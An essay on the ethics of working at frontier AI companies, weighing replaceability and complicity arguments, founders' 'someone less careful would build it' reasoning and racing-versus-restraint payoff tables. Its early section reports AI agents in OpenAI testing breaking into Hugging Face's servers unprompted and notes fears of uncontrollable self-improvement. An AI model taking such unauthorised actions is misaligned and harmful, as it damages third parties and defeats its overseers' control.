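# Complicity, clean hands and replaceability: the moral dispute over working on frontier AI

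## What the dispute is about

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general AI models. Some of their founders and many of their employees believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. One reason they often give for taking part anyway is that someone less careful would otherwise do the same work. Critics answer that this prediction is false, or that it is no excuse even if true. The dispute involves both moral philosophy, where people have long argued about helping with a harm that will happen regardless, and the study of how companies and governments compete.

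In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), written in September 2026, two weeks after he left, the safety researcher Joe Benton described a dilemma facing people he knows at AI companies. They want to do right by the world but feel stuck in the race between companies and between countries to build the most powerful AI first. In his account, if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they carry on, they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves".

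The first half of that dilemma is a prediction about who would replace a worker who left, and it could be wrong. The second half depends on the word "participating", which carries the moral idea that having a hand in a harm counts against a person, over and above whether the harm occurs. Someone who trusted the prediction and cared only about whether the harm occurs would stay without feeling any dilemma.

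### Why insiders think so much is at stake

The companies want AI models to take over the research that produces better AI models, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Benton fears that this would make already fast progress impossible to control. The companies hope to reach superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly everything, but no one has a reliable method for making such a system do what its makers want. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Models have already misbehaved outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of another AI company,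 Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage.

The heads of the leading companies have said as much in public for years. In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

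Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Amodei has put it at 10% to 25% and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, at around 20%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, gives 10% to 20% but says any such number is a wild guess. He is surely right, but the moral question arises even without an agreed number. An engineer who agrees with LeCun faces little or no dilemma, but one who believes the chance is one in ten and builds anyway needs to justify doing so, whether or not that estimate is correct.

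### Founding, capabilities work and safety work

People argue about "working on frontier AI" as though it were one act. It covers at least three, and they need different defences.

A person can found a frontier company, as Amodei and his co-founders did with Anthropic, which adds another competitor to the race. A person can also do capabilities work at an existing company, making AI models more powerful by, for example, training larger or better ones. Jacob Coxon did this kind of research for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Or a person can do safety work, which is meant to make AI models behave as intended or to detect when they do not. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for a safety job, helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

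The case for doing safety work at a frontier AI company is the easiest to make, but it doesn't establish whether the company ought to exist. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends considering some safety, policy and security jobs on the ground that the people in them can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Protecting a powerful model from thieves, for instance, is probably useful whoever owns it. Someone could accept this and consistently think both that Anthropic's founding was a disaster and that, now that the company exists, good people should do safety work there.

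Arguments for capabilities work don't extend to founders either. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defended taking a capabilities job for a while in order to learn. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about a six-thousandth to the field's effort, and what that researcher learns might later be worth much more to safety. The same adviser noted that this reasoning "doesn't apply to big actors, like significant labs or funders", and a founder adds more to the field than one researcher does. Founders also face a different question from their employees once the company is running. Umoh (2026) observed in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that employees ask whether to stay, while the people in charge have to ask whether to slow down.

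The line between capabilities work and safety work is not sharp. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way of controlling models and arguably sped up the field by making them more useful. Many employees of AI companies do neither capabilities nor safety work. 80,000 Hours counts sales, fundraising, marketing and operations among the jobs whose main effect is to help the company succeed, and so to bring more powerful models sooner. A person in such a job needs much the same defence as a capabilities researcher, because doing the job well raises money for the next model.

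A job title is a poor guide to which argument somebody needs. That depends more on what the person adds, which may be a new competitor, faster AI development, or a reduction in risk large enough to outweigh any acceleration that comes with it.

### The terms of the argument

A counterfactual is what would have happened if a person or company had acted otherwise. For example, a man drives his neighbour to the station. If he hadn't, she would have taken the bus and caught the same train, so his lift made her morning more comfortable but was not the reason she got to London.

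The replaceability argument applies this to jobs. On this view, a person's effect in a job is only the difference between what they do and what their replacement would have done. If a café will sell about as much coffee whichever of its best two applicants it hires, the one who gets the job can't take credit for all the sales. Founders use a version of this, the less-careful-rival argument, to claim that a careful company should build dangerous AI because a less careful one otherwise will. Someone who has had one drink reasons the same way when he takes the car keys from a friend who has had five. He may well be right that he is the safer driver, but it is still fair to ask whether anybody has to drive.

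To show what is right, the argument also needs a moral premise. This is usually consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its results compared with the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates it with promises. For the classic utilitarians, who judged results by pleasure and pain, if breaking a promise is wrong, that is only because of its effect on the people it lets down. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, even when they would lead to better results. A deontologist can think it wrong to break a promise to a dying friend even if nobody will ever find out or be worse off.

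A constraint is a deontological rule against a kind of act, such as harming people without their consent. Constraints are odd, and important here, because they forbid an act even when it would prevent more acts of the same kind. A shop assistant who accepts a constraint against stealing won't take money from the till, even if her small theft would stop two colleagues from making larger ones. In the textbook case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. Explaining why the surgeon should not do this is harder for consequentialists than for people who believe in constraints.

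Deontologists disagree about how strong constraints are. Some treat them as absolute. Others think a constraint can give way, especially when breaking it is the only way to avoid catastrophe (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011, *Deontological ethics*). The difference matters more in this dispute than in most because the dispute is about catastrophe. If a person believes that building dangerous AI breaks an absolute constraint, the argument about less careful rivals can't justify it to her, even if its factual claims are true. If she believes the constraint can give way, she still faces the counterfactual question she may have hoped to avoid, because she has to find out whether joining the race would help avert the catastrophe and whether nothing else would.

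Three more terms concern a person's relation to a wrong. Complicity is sharing responsibility for a wrong that others commit, by helping or joining them. Someone who keeps watch while friends burgle a house takes nothing himself, but few people would call him innocent. Clean hands means keeping oneself out of wrongdoing, even when that does not prevent it. For example, a student might refuse to buy a cheap bicycle that she knows is stolen, even though someone else will soon buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of deontological theories based on this idea, in which each person's first duty is to "keep our own agency free of moral taint". Integrity is acting in line with one's deepest commitments. A vegetarian shows integrity when he turns down a well-paid job at a slaughterhouse, even though someone else will soon fill it. His reason differs from the student's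 because he need not think that the person who takes the job is doing wrong.

Consequentialism and deontology can each support either joining the companies or refusing to. A consequentialist who thinks that a new company speeds up the race will condemn founding it. Some deontologists distinguish causing harm from helping another person to do it or hastening a harm that was coming anyway, and hold that good enough results can justify the latter two.

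### What would happen otherwise, and whether it matters

Two people who disagree about joining a frontier AI company may disagree about what would happen if the candidate turned the job down, or about whether that matters. These disagreements look alike from the outside, because in both cases one person takes the job and the other is appalled.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if a careful company stays out of the AI race and 10% if it enters, but 4 of those 10 percentage points would come from the company's own models. A consequentialist approves of entering because the total risk falls. Someone who accepts a constraint against exposing people to a risk of death without their consent objects because the company itself would impose 4 points of risk. They agree on every figure, so further study of the AI race would not resolve their disagreement.

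If the careful company's entry instead provokes its rivals to hurry, and the total risk rises to 14%, the consequentialist also opposes the company, unless she thinks getting AI's benefits sooner is worth two extra points of risk. Otherwise, both people oppose it, and their difference in moral theory no longer affects what the company should do. The moral disagreement matters only if the claim about what would otherwise happen is roughly true. If that claim is false, the less-careful-rival argument fails on its own terms.

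People often make both objections at once. 80,000 Hours replies to the replaceability argument that a company's offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the runner-up, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. This objection is factual, and it would fail if the runner-up were just as good. The guide adds that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even if the work would get done either way. That objection doesn't depend on who the runner-up is. Asking what would change a person's mind can show which objection she is relying on. If she would take the job on learning that a reckless person was next in line, her objection was about the facts.

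The claim that someone else would do the work can be true for one engineer, doubtful for a founder and false for all companies and governments together. Nolan reported that Coxon asked his fellow researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. One engineer who resigns may change very little, because someone else will have her job within weeks, but a thousand who act together might change what happens. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the original hope that overall risk from AI would be lower with Anthropic than if the company did not exist. Whether that hope was sound depends on what rivals would have done without Anthropic, not on how many people wanted the founder's job. If every company and government stopped at once, nobody would be left to do the work.

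## The founders' argument that someone less careful would build it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He then proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the field's fifty or so best people on start-up-style pay, while a nonprofit held the technology for the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. OpenAI launched that December.

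Altman and Musk did plan some precautions. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. They also meant to ask for regulation, but only once the lab was under way. In June of that year, in an exchange reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until then, so that he could present it as the thinking of someone already doing the work. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The order was reasonable, since people listen to a builder who asks for rules. But it also meant that, before trying very hard to find out whether anybody could slow AI, the two men acted on the belief that nobody could stop it.

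### Each company as an answer to the last

In those years Musk worried about DeepMind, the laboratory Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. "If they win, it will be really bad news", Musk wrote in a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes, adding that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a human can.) This fear is about who would hold power and has little to do with sloppy engineering, though the phrase "less careful" tends to cover both.

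Musk left OpenAI a few years after helping to found it. He had hoped it would be a counterweight to Google and later complained about what it had become (Fortune, 2023). By July 2023 he had a new company, xAI. Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and therefore racing each other to build a superintelligent AI that stays aligned with human interests. Musk's case for xAI looks much like Altman's case for OpenAI, with OpenAI replacing Google as the rival to counter, but ordinary commercial rivalry would produce the same behaviour.

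Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have since presented their company as the more responsible one, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. The fullest early statement of their case is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They wrote that they might have preferred an AI transition that took centuries, but they had to prepare for the future they expected.

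The founders' main reason for building was different from Altman's. They argued that good safety research needs the largest models. Some of the worst failures may appear only in AI systems close to human level, and some safety methods don't work at all on small models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people who have one will be best placed to prove it. This argument doesn't require a company to be first, and a laboratory slightly behind the leader could do most of the work. For a while, Anthropic behaved roughly that way. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

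Anthropic's more recent statements are closer to Altman's email. The company trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about the values it wants the model to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Dario Amodei (2026) dropped that condition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describing the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". So the feared rival has changed again, from Google to the Chinese government.

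### The argument in four premises

With the history taken out, the argument goes like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway.
2. The companies and countries that could build it differ in how careful they are.
3. A careful company at the front changes the outcome for the better.
4. The good it does there outweighs the harm of any speeding up.

Therefore a careful company should build powerful AI.

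The premises are nearly all factual claims. Only the last includes a value judgement, because it weighs how much sooner AI will arrive against how much safer it will be, and people can agree on both amounts but disagree about whether the trade is good. Most of the argument's moral content is in the step from the premises to the conclusion, which someone who believes in moral constraints can reject.

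Altman claimed in 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from ever developing AI. Even if that is true, a new company could still bring AI forward by several years, which matters a great deal if safety research is behind. The founders' argument therefore depends on a much stronger claim, that powerful AI will arrive at about the same time whatever their company does, and their statements give little support for it. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf denies even the weaker claim. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, because regulation shapes what companies find it profitable to build. He blames the race on a handful of lightly regulated companies chasing customers and investors. On his account, the founders are describing the results of their own industry's incentives as if they were inevitable.

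The founders have described at least three ways a careful company could change the outcome, and not all of them require it to be at the front. Altman's was to build AI before Google did. Anthropic's 2023 case was about access to large models for research. Amodei now relies most on what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says he asks new recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the idea is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Yet in the same essay he says democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, which is Altman's mechanism applied to countries instead of companies.

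All three mechanisms work only if safety is hard but possible. Anthropic divided the future into three kinds of scenario in 2023, and the division turns out to be useful here. If safety is easy, catastrophic accidents are unlikely whoever builds AI, so a careful company prevents few of them. If safety is impossible, care doesn't help, and the company's own conclusion was that nobody should develop very advanced AI. Its job would then be to sound the alarm. Only in between, where a catastrophe is plausible but good work could avert it, does having a careful builder make a large difference to whether AI goes out of control. (Fears about dictatorship are another matter. They get worse if safety is easy, because then an AI really will do what its owner wants.)

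So the founders need some confidence that they are in the middle. Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job, but doesn't really argue for it. That seems fair as a comment on the opening of Amodei's essay. Amodei does give reasons for thinking that risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, but the risk could still be too high even if every developer did these things well.

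Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, though many people dispute this.

### How much rests on it

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote parts of Claude's constitution, thinks the only viable justifications for developing superintelligence now appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it instead. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. Given how little anyone understands about developing superintelligence safely, he does not think that cures or economic growth currently justify any company, Anthropic included, in doing so. He suspects this holds even for selfish people who care only about the next few decades, since they too would probably do better to wait a few years for safer methods.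 He also warns that some arguments that appeal to what others will do are bad, such as wanting to be part of the action since it's happening anyway.

This is a stronger position than Amodei's. Amodei has always counted AI's benefits as a reason to build it in their own right. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it undesirable implies that a pause would be bad even if everyone joined it, so his argument from AI's benefits doesn't depend on rivals being careless.

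Carlsmith doesn't think the benefits of building superintelligence are enough to justify the risks. If he is right, building it could be excused only if rivals would go ahead anyway. It is therefore important whether such rivals exist, and whether using them as an excuse leads more people to become rivals.

### How the belief can create the race

The argument's form is a problem because every company can make it about the others. Altman made it about Google, and Musk made it about DeepMind. Anthropic makes it about developers less focused on safety. They can't all be the most careful, though this alone doesn't show that any one of them is wrong. The deeper problem is that a company that enters the race because others are in it becomes another competitor the next founder can cite as evidence.

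Askell had worked on this problem before she joined Anthropic. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, treated responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which companies that each follow their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two small tables show two quite different ways this can happen.

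Suppose a company and its one rival must each choose whether to hold back or race. Each outcome has two numbers, the company's first and the rival's second, which measure how good it is by each one's own standards, counting money, survival and anything else it cares about. At first, assume that racing alone scores 5.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
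| **Company races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So it races whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. A company would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so mistrust isn't the cause here.

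Now suppose that racing alone pays 3, and leave everything else as it was.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a company that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, which earns it 4 rather than 3, while a company that expects its rival to race does best by racing. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one half. If both companies put the chance at 40%, both race and both get 1. Each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

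The objection is strong when racing alone has a payoff of 3, because the belief that someone less careful will build it anyway can then be the whole cause of the race. That belief may also be accurate, which makes it hard to argue with. A founder can see that everyone is racing, but that doesn't tell him what they would do if they trusted one another.

Amodei recognises that other people's beliefs can be self-fulfilling. In the same essay where he calls the arrival of powerful AI inevitable, he criticises the idea that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Askell and colleagues similarly warned that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

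Which table is closer to the truth depends on what the founder thinks he would win. If the market is enormous and the danger modest, racing alone might well be worth 5. But a founder who thinks that hurried development could kill everybody, himself included, ought to find the lower number more plausible, because he would be the one hurrying. Mutual trust should therefore help most among people who give the highest estimates of catastrophe. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to something in the tables. Limited gains from exploiting a rival's restraint lower the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3, and high trust raises *p*. The other three are a large shared benefit from cooperating, a large shared loss from racing, and a small loss for a company whose restraint nobody returns. Reducing that last loss would help a lot. If holding back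 alone were worth 0.8 instead of 0, a company would need only a little over a one-in-six chance of its rival's restraint to make its own restraint worthwhile.

### Rivals who would go ahead regardless

Carlsmith replies that a careful company's decision isn't correlated with the decisions of some of its rivals. Some decision theorists think that a person facing a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate if the other player reasons in the same way. Two people who think alike will probably reach the same decision, so each should pick the policy she would want both to follow. Applied to AI, this suggests that a careful company should stay out of the race, as it would wish every company to do. Carlsmith accepts that this reasoning has force but says it fails here, because some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would charge ahead whatever anyone else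 did. A careful company's restraint would therefore neither indicate nor cause theirs.

The tables can also show this if the two players have different payoffs. If the careful company gets 3 from racing alone and its rival gets 5, the rival races whatever the careful company does. The careful company would prefer mutual restraint, but since the rival will race, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it races too. Its belief that the rival would race is true and did not cause the rival to race. The argument about a less careful rival therefore survives the objection, provided there really is such a rival.

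Public statements in September 2026 give some evidence about who the less careful builder would be. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei called for slower development in an essay, and within nine hours on the 12th, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it. Musk, who ten years earlier had feared that Hassabis would set up a dictatorship, commented "Dario is right". These are only statements, but the 2016 picture of DeepMind would not have led anyone to expect them. They suggest that founders are not very good judges of which rivals are beyond persuading.

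Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is a better candidate. He rejected a coordinated slowdown and wrote that each company has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely, as Huamani reported. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that much of the industry runs on, also said that market forces were enough. But a company can refuse to coordinate without vowing to go ahead regardless. Zuckerberg's stated view is that Meta can be safe by itself. If he came to think that a model was dangerous, he would have to slow down to follow his own principle, though it is unclear whether he would do so.

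Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having the same sort of second thoughts, and Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. But even if Chinese companies wouldn't choose to slow down, they might not keep the same pace. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown within the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

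This limits what Carlsmith's reply can justify. If the one rival who would go ahead regardless is some months behind, the careful companies have a reason to stay ahead of it, but no reason to go faster than that requires. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead allows implies the same. The reply therefore does little to justify careful companies racing each other at full speed.

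What a company gives up is better evidence of how careful it is than what it says, since it can endorse restraint for good publicity or reject it as a bargaining position. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know that their calls for restraint were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the companies already on top.

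Anthropic has since done a little of what he asked. It will wait 14 days before putting a new frontier model to work on improving the next one, and it is delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) described in *AI*. Fourteen days is well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. This is about what one would expect from a company that wants mutual restraint but fears ending up with the 0. A rival could learn more from a conditional offer, in which a company names the others that would have to stop, promises to stop if they do, and lets outsiders check. If a company turned down such an offer without objecting to the checks, that would be strong evidence that it would race regardless. Until someone makes such an offer, "they would do it anyway" is partly a guess by people whose businesses depend on its being true.

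### Supporting a slowdown without going first

A founder can, without hypocrisy, build frontier AI and also ask governments to slow it down. The founders' argument is that a careful company should build because others will, so an enforceable agreement that stops the others removes the reason to build. Suppose a company gets 5 if it races alone, while each company gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Both would rather hold back together than race each other, but they can't reach that outcome by acting separately.

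A law could get both companies to hold back. Suppose a government penalises racing heavily enough to take 2 points off its value. Racing alone is then worth 3 instead of 5, and mutual racing is worth −1 instead of 1. Holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other company does, and each ends up with 4. Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect. A founder can therefore rationally race while lobbying for the penalty that would stop him. If racing alone is worth only 3 even without a penalty, reliable evidence that the rival is holding back is enough to make him hold back too.

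Amodei's September plan contains both kinds of remedy. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check what it is doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body for testing models. OpenAI says it will support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

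Amodei came to see value in a slowdown recently. He writes that one made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This shift did not come from a change in his view of rivals.

Backing a slowdown doesn't prove that a founder was sincere all along. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed pacing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may be happy for everyone to slow down if they all keep their current positions, so the details of what it supports matter. A compulsory wait before a new model can help build its successor would probably hold back whoever has the best model the most, so it is hard to explain as a trick for staying ahead. Rules that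 mainly burden small newcomers would look much more suspicious.

A founder who uses the less-careful-rival argument to justify building superintelligence should not lobby against workable rules that would also bind his rivals, because doing so helps preserve the conditions he cites as his excuse. The excuse also has to stop applying at some point. Altman has said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which, taken literally, means that past a certain level of danger OpenAI should hold back even if nobody else does. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

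## The individual's argument: how much difference one worker makes

"Someone else would do it" is more believable from an employee than from a founder, because AI companies have other applicants. Philosophers and economists worked out most of the theory of replaceability in the early 2010s, with doctors and bankers in mind.

### From the charity doctor to the harmful job

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work as a charity doctor in a poor country, where she would save ten lives a week. Many people want charity jobs, so if Sophie turned this one down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves one extra life a week, rather than the ten we would naturally credit her with.

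MacAskill compared this with earning a high salary and giving most of it away. Someone else would fill Sophie's seat at a bank too, but that person probably wouldn't donate two thirds of the pay, so nearly all the good her donations do would not have happened otherwise. He guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. She could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have worked for, and half the good of her own charity work would have happened without her (2 × 10 ÷ ½ = 40). He used one half here but nine tenths in the doctor example, so the discount for replaceability was a guess that varied even within the original paper.

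The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company whose emissions hurt people worldwide. If she had refused the job, another engineer would have taken it and the company would emit just as much. She might even cause slightly lower emissions than the other engineer would, because she cares about the damage, and she would give her salary to good causes. MacAskill concludes that taking the job can be better than taking a harmless one that pays much less, and adds that even the company's victims would want her to take it. He doesn't extend this argument to hit men or concentration camp guards.

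An engineer who fears advanced AI can make the same argument. She can reason that another engineer would train the larger model just as well, so her effect on the speed of AI is nil, and that she can donate her large salary to safety research. MacAskill warned in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than this, depending on the facts. He set the complications aside because they didn't affect his philosophical point, but they matter a great deal to someone with an actual job offer.

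### What 80,000 Hours took back

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a worker's direct effect is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It withdrew the simple version of this argument in July 2015, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, and apologised. Subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway shows that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If a job does a lot of harm and half of it would have happened anyway, the worker still adds a lot of harm by taking the job.

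If the worker had turned the job down, the employer might have found nobody else at the same salary. The post would then have stayed empty, so the worker makes the whole difference. Even if there was a runner-up, that person may be much worse at the job, since employers often say they struggle to hire. The runner-up also takes another job, perhaps displacing a third person. When the employer is harmful, this last effect can go either way, because a rejected candidate still speeds up AI by joining a rival AI company but not by writing hospital software.

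80,000 Hours also worried that its early advice might have caused the opposite mistake, putting some people off jobs at very useful organisations, including its own, because they thought someone else would do the work anyway. It now suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. This is an unusual question for an interview, but the answer is probably more useful than theorising.

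### How much of the lost work comes back

Economists typically use two elasticities to estimate how much labour a market replaces when somebody withdraws. The elasticity of demand, *Ed*, is the percentage by which employers cut staff when wages rise by 1%. The elasticity of supply, *Es*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work grows in response to the same rise.

Take a field of 1,000 researchers, with *Ed* equal to 1 and *Es* equal to 0.5, and suppose that 15 of them quit on principle. Employers compete for those who are left, and wages rise by 1%. The higher pay draws in five new people (0.5% of 1,000). It also leads employers to make do with ten fewer (1% of 1,000). At that wage the market balances again, with five of the 15 replaced and ten gone for good. So two thirds of the withdrawn labour is lost, and in general the share lost is

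*Ed* / (*Ed* + *Es*).

The share is large when employers are sensitive to wages and few outsiders would switch into the field for slightly more money, and small when many would.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) uses probabilities to answer the objection that no company adjusts its pay because one person said no. Suppose one more applicant would lower the going wage from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is a 50% chance that some employer would hire at the lower wage but not the higher one. The applicant then adds half a job on average, even though often nothing visible happens. The article puts the number of jobs added per extra applicant near zero where a licensing system fixes the number of posts, as with trainee barristers in Britain, probably below a half in banking and consultancy, and close to one in highly specialised jobs. But it found little research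 that measures the elasticities for any particular industry. The values of 1 and 0.5 above are only illustrations, and any precise figure for frontier AI would be made up.

There are reasons to put AI researchers towards the high end. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, which uses the same fraction, points out that some firms don't have a fixed number of posts. They hire everyone who is good enough, so when a good candidate declines, they end up with one fewer employee. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under Kuhn's post that firms can raise that standard as more people enter a field, so over time the result should look much like ordinary supply and demand. That seems right, but it only means the fraction is less than one. In the same discussion, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put it between 0.2 and 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

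*How Substitutable Are Workers?* examines what happened to wages at firms where a worker died. Wages rose for colleagues in the same occupation, as one would expect if the firm couldn't easily hire a substitute from outside and relied more on its existing staff. When the firm lost a manager or a highly skilled worker, wages in other occupations fell, apparently because those colleagues' work was worth less without that person. Frontier AI companies pay very well and hire fast, which 80,000 Hours takes as signs that they are short of talent.

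All of this applies only to people who leave the field, since a researcher who turns down Anthropic and joins OpenAI is still working on frontier AI.

### A capabilities researcher and a safety researcher

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capabilities researcher would bring dangerous AI forward by three days for each year she works, and a typical extra recruit would bring it forward by two. If an equally good person would certainly replace her, her effect is zero. If a typical recruit would certainly replace her, it is one day. But if the market replaces only a third of the labour she withholds, dangerous AI would still come forward by about 0.7 days without her (a third of two), so her effect is about 2.3 days, more than three quarters of the harm she appears to do. Her donations might outweigh that harm, which would be zero under the simple argument.

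For a safety researcher, where everyone ends up working matters more. Suppose he would do 6 units of good in a year at a frontier company, after subtracting any harm from making its models more useful, and 5 at an independent research group. The runner-up for the company job would do 4 at the company and 2 at the group, which has room for both of them.

| | Researcher | Runner-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
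| **Researcher takes the company job** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **Researcher declines, runner-up gets it** | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| **Researcher declines, post stays empty** | 5 | 2 | 7 |

A candidate may be better than the runner-up and do more good at the company than he would anywhere else. He should still turn the job down if it would go to the runner-up and the difference between the good done there and elsewhere is larger for the runner-up than for him. If the post would otherwise stay empty, he should accept. This is easy to miss when comparing only how much good each would do in the job, which leaves out what the displaced candidate would do instead. Candidates do have alternatives outside the companies. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' AI systems are.

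### Too replaceable to do harm, too exceptional to leave

People at AI companies can't be both replaceable and exceptional in the same piece of work, though they can be tempted to say that they do little harm because they are replaceable and a lot of good because they are exceptional. If a colleague would have trained the model equally well, that colleague would also have produced whatever benefits come from training it well.

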